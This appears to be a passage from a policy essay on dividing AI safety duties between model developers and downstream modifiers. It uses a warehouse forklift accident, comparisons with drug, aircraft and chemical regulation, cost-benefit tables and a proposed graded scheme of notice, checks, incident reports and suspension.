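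Williams and colleagues' definition excludes companies that use a model as it is for a specific purpose. This exclusion is awkward because it might leave out a toy maker that puts an unmodified model in a teddy bear. But they also count changes to a model's prompt as modifications, so nearly every product built on a model could fall inside the definition.

They compare three options:

- **Regulate the companies that modify models.** An authority could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. But there are thousands of these companies, many of them small, and they may not know enough about the original model to judge the risk.
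- **Regulate the original developers.** This keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on checks that many developers already make. But developers might respond by watching their partners too closely or banning useful modifications, and the regulator could not act directly against a reckless partner.
- **Add no new regulation.** Governments could clarify how liability law applies and publish voluntary guidance. This is the cheapest option, but companies may ignore the guidance, and injured people may struggle to prove what went wrong.

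Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original developers and downstream companies. They argue that when governments regulate original developers, they should require those developers to consider how others might modify their models. Governments should then monitor the results and be ready to regulate some downstream companies if serious risks remain.

This cautious order fits the evidence they had in March 2025, when they found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". They acknowledged that this might be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. But waiting for proof means waiting for more people to be injured, as the delivery driver was. Governments should not need several accidents before acting on machines that can injure people.

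### What drugs, aircraft and chemicals suggest

Williams and colleagues also describe how other industries divide these duties. A company that makes a generic copy of a drug must show the regulator that the copy is equivalent to the original. In the United States, for example, a generic must have the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. In the EU and the UK, a company that changes an approved drug may only have to notify the regulator of a minor change, but needs approval for a major one.

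A partner could show that its modified model passes the same safety tests as the original. This would work if the partner retrained the model on its dispatch records and kept using it to draft schedules, but not if the partner used it to steer forklifts. If nobody had tested the original for steering, the modified model could match it on every test and still be dangerous.

Aircraft are a better comparison. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to an approved aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, and to get one it must show that the whole aircraft is still safe. The warehouse partner would likewise have to test the model, the software and the trucks together. The company making the change does the work, which supports the first position. But aviation regulators have established standards for judging the result, which AI regulators mostly lack. A developer may also update its model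 far more often than a manufacturer redesigns an aircraft.

Chemical rules put more of the burden on the supplier. A company that sells certain ingredients for explosives in the EU must verify that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious transactions. US makers of food additives must include directions for safe use. EU food companies must record whom they buy from and sell to, so that they can trace a contaminated ingredient.

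These suppliers have to check, warn and keep records, but do not have to supervise the buyer's factory. That seems a reasonable minimum for AI developers too. A developer that runs the model itself can do more, because it supplies its product one answer at a time and can stop if it learns of a danger.

### What a developer's check is worth

To illustrate the argument from control, suppose a forklift accident would cost $10 million and has a 1% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $100,000. A $20,000 safety check by the developer is worth its cost if it cuts the risk by more than a fifth. The check is much more useful if the developer can see how the partner uses the model.

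| | Developer can see the use | Developer cannot see the use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident without the check | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of an accident with the check | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Average saving | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| Saving minus the cost of the check | $40,000 | −$10,000 |

If a check costs $20,000 and an accident would cost $10 million, the check pays for itself when it lowers the chance of an accident by at least 0.2 percentage points. A developer should therefore make the check if it can see how a partner uses its system, and otherwise spend the money on something else.

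The result changes if the partner acts first. Suppose the partner can spend $10,000 to review its own system and cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%, saving $50,000 on average. If the developer's check then cuts the chance only to 0.4%, it saves another $10,000 on average and is no longer worth its cost, even though the developer can see everything. This supports leaving most checks to the partner, provided the partner actually does them.

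Work on the model itself is different because it helps many partners at once. Suppose the developer spends $200,000 on finding and fixing the model's trouble with locations, and this lowers the chance of a $10 million accident by 0.1 percentage points at each of 50 partners. The expected saving is $10,000 per partner, or $500,000 in total. A developer that cannot see what any of its partners do with the model may therefore still have good reason to test and improve it.

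These sums include everyone's costs and savings, but a developer will mainly consider its own. If it would never have to pay for the accident, spending $20,000 on the check looks like a pure loss, however much the check would save the driver. The figures also leave out any loss of privacy, such as when the developer can learn about the forklifts only by reading what shift managers write about their staff.

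### Whether a developer may choose not to see

A developer partly decides how much it can see when it chooses how to supply its model. Supplying it in a way that hides the forklifts would lose the check's net benefit, which is $40,000 on the figures above, so this is worth doing only if it brings advantages worth more than that.

There are often good reasons for a developer not to see how a partner uses its system. A hospital may need to keep patients' records away from the developer, an army may need a closed network, and researchers may need the weights to study a model properly. But a developer may also prefer not to see so that it can plead ignorance. Reed and colleagues find the same incentive among companies that use AI in regulated activities.

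The test Barrett and colleagues propose would make this excuse harder to use, because it covers companies that had the opportunity to develop a capability. If the developer could easily have kept logs for the forklift partner, and nobody needed the privacy, the lack of logs should not excuse it. But a strict reading would go too far. Nearly every developer could insist on supplying its models only through an API it monitors, so hardly any could justify offering them on a closed network or as downloadable weights.

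A fairer rule would require developers to take more care before release if they will be less able to intervene afterwards. Partnership on AI mentions a proposal to hold open models to a higher standard when testing for misuse, because their developers have fewer ways to intervene after release. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers build in a safety margin, or "buffer", for the modifications their partners are likely to make. A developer that supplies a closed network could also ask what machines the model will control, require an emergency stop that works without the model, and make the customer promise to report accidents. If it did all this, it could reasonably defend itself by saying that it had not seen a particular danger.

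According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would not let the provider of a general-purpose AI system escape the high-risk rules just by adding a disclaimer to its terms of service. The disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's own materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

Developers of open models could fairly object that higher standards before release would favour large companies that sell access through an API. Partnership on AI acknowledges that having one company perform several roles may simplify accountability but also centralises control. The standards should therefore depend on how dangerous a model's likely uses are. A small model that sorts emails should not need the same testing as one sold for controlling machinery.

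### A duty that grows with the danger

A graded duty could combine several of these proposals, requiring little of most partners and more of those whose systems could hurt someone.

| Duty | When it would apply | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changed use | The partner lets the model control equipment or removes a human check | The partner tells the developer |
| Extra checks | The new use involves higher-stakes autonomy | The partner tests the whole system, and the developer shares the model's known weaknesses |
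| Incident reports | Someone is hurt or narrowly escapes injury | The partner tells the developer, and serious cases go to a regulator |
| Suspension | Serious harm is happening or imminent | The operator or partner stops the system, or the developer does if they fail to act |

Giving notice is the least burdensome of these duties, since it may take only a short form. Partners that compete with the developer would object to revealing their plans, so the form should cover the danger and not the product. Williams and colleagues suggest that some companies might eventually also have to register with a public authority, if they knowingly made significant changes to a regulated model's safeguards or had other reasons to think they had created an unacceptable risk. The researchers worry that small companies might leave the market, or ignore the rules if they thought they would not be caught.

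One warning sign they propose is how much computing power a company used to modify the model. Like the EU's compute threshold, this measure would miss the forklifts. Wang and colleagues give an example of companies avoiding a technical definition. EU rules on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory technique, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which can also alter a plant's genes. A rule that applied whenever a model steers a vehicle among people would be harder to avoid.

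Extra checks would take the most resources. Williams and colleagues discuss requiring companies to produce safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. They warn that if many companies need safety cases, there may not be enough experts to write and review them, and the quality could fall. Wang and colleagues would object to any check that tested the model alone.

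Regulators would also have to decide what counts as safe enough. Reed and colleagues suggest that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human in the same situation. British law already sets this standard for automated vehicles, which must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A warehouse could apply it by comparing the model's near misses per thousand trips with those of its best human drivers.

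Incident reports take little effort to write, but companies may fear the consequences of filing them. Reed and colleagues warn that a problem found while monitoring for one regulator can become evidence that several others use. Regulators could encourage reporting by reducing penalties for companies that come forward promptly. The UK's data protection regulator already promises to take self-reporting into account.

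Regulators also need enough staff to read the reports. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, and not all of them worked on enforcement. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 200 people to implement the AI Act. Until regulators have enough staff, it would make sense to send them only reports of serious injuries and repeated failures, and leave developers to look for patterns in the rest.

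Suspending a system has the strongest support when the danger is immediate. Barrett and colleagues quote guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that deployment should "cease in a safe manner" if severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent. Reed and colleagues want human reviewers to have access to logs while a system is running, and possibly the authority to suspend it. They add that the EU AI Act requires a company using a high-risk system to suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a risk.

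A mistaken suspension could ruin a small company. Partners that compete with the developer have particular reason to object to its intervention, as do governments that don't want a supplier to interrupt their work. The duty to intervene should therefore fall first on the people closest to the machine. In the warehouse, the operator can see whether a forklift is carrying a load and can lower the load before switching the system off. The developer should step in only if the operator and the partner fail to act, and it should know beforehand how the forklifts will behave when the model stops responding.
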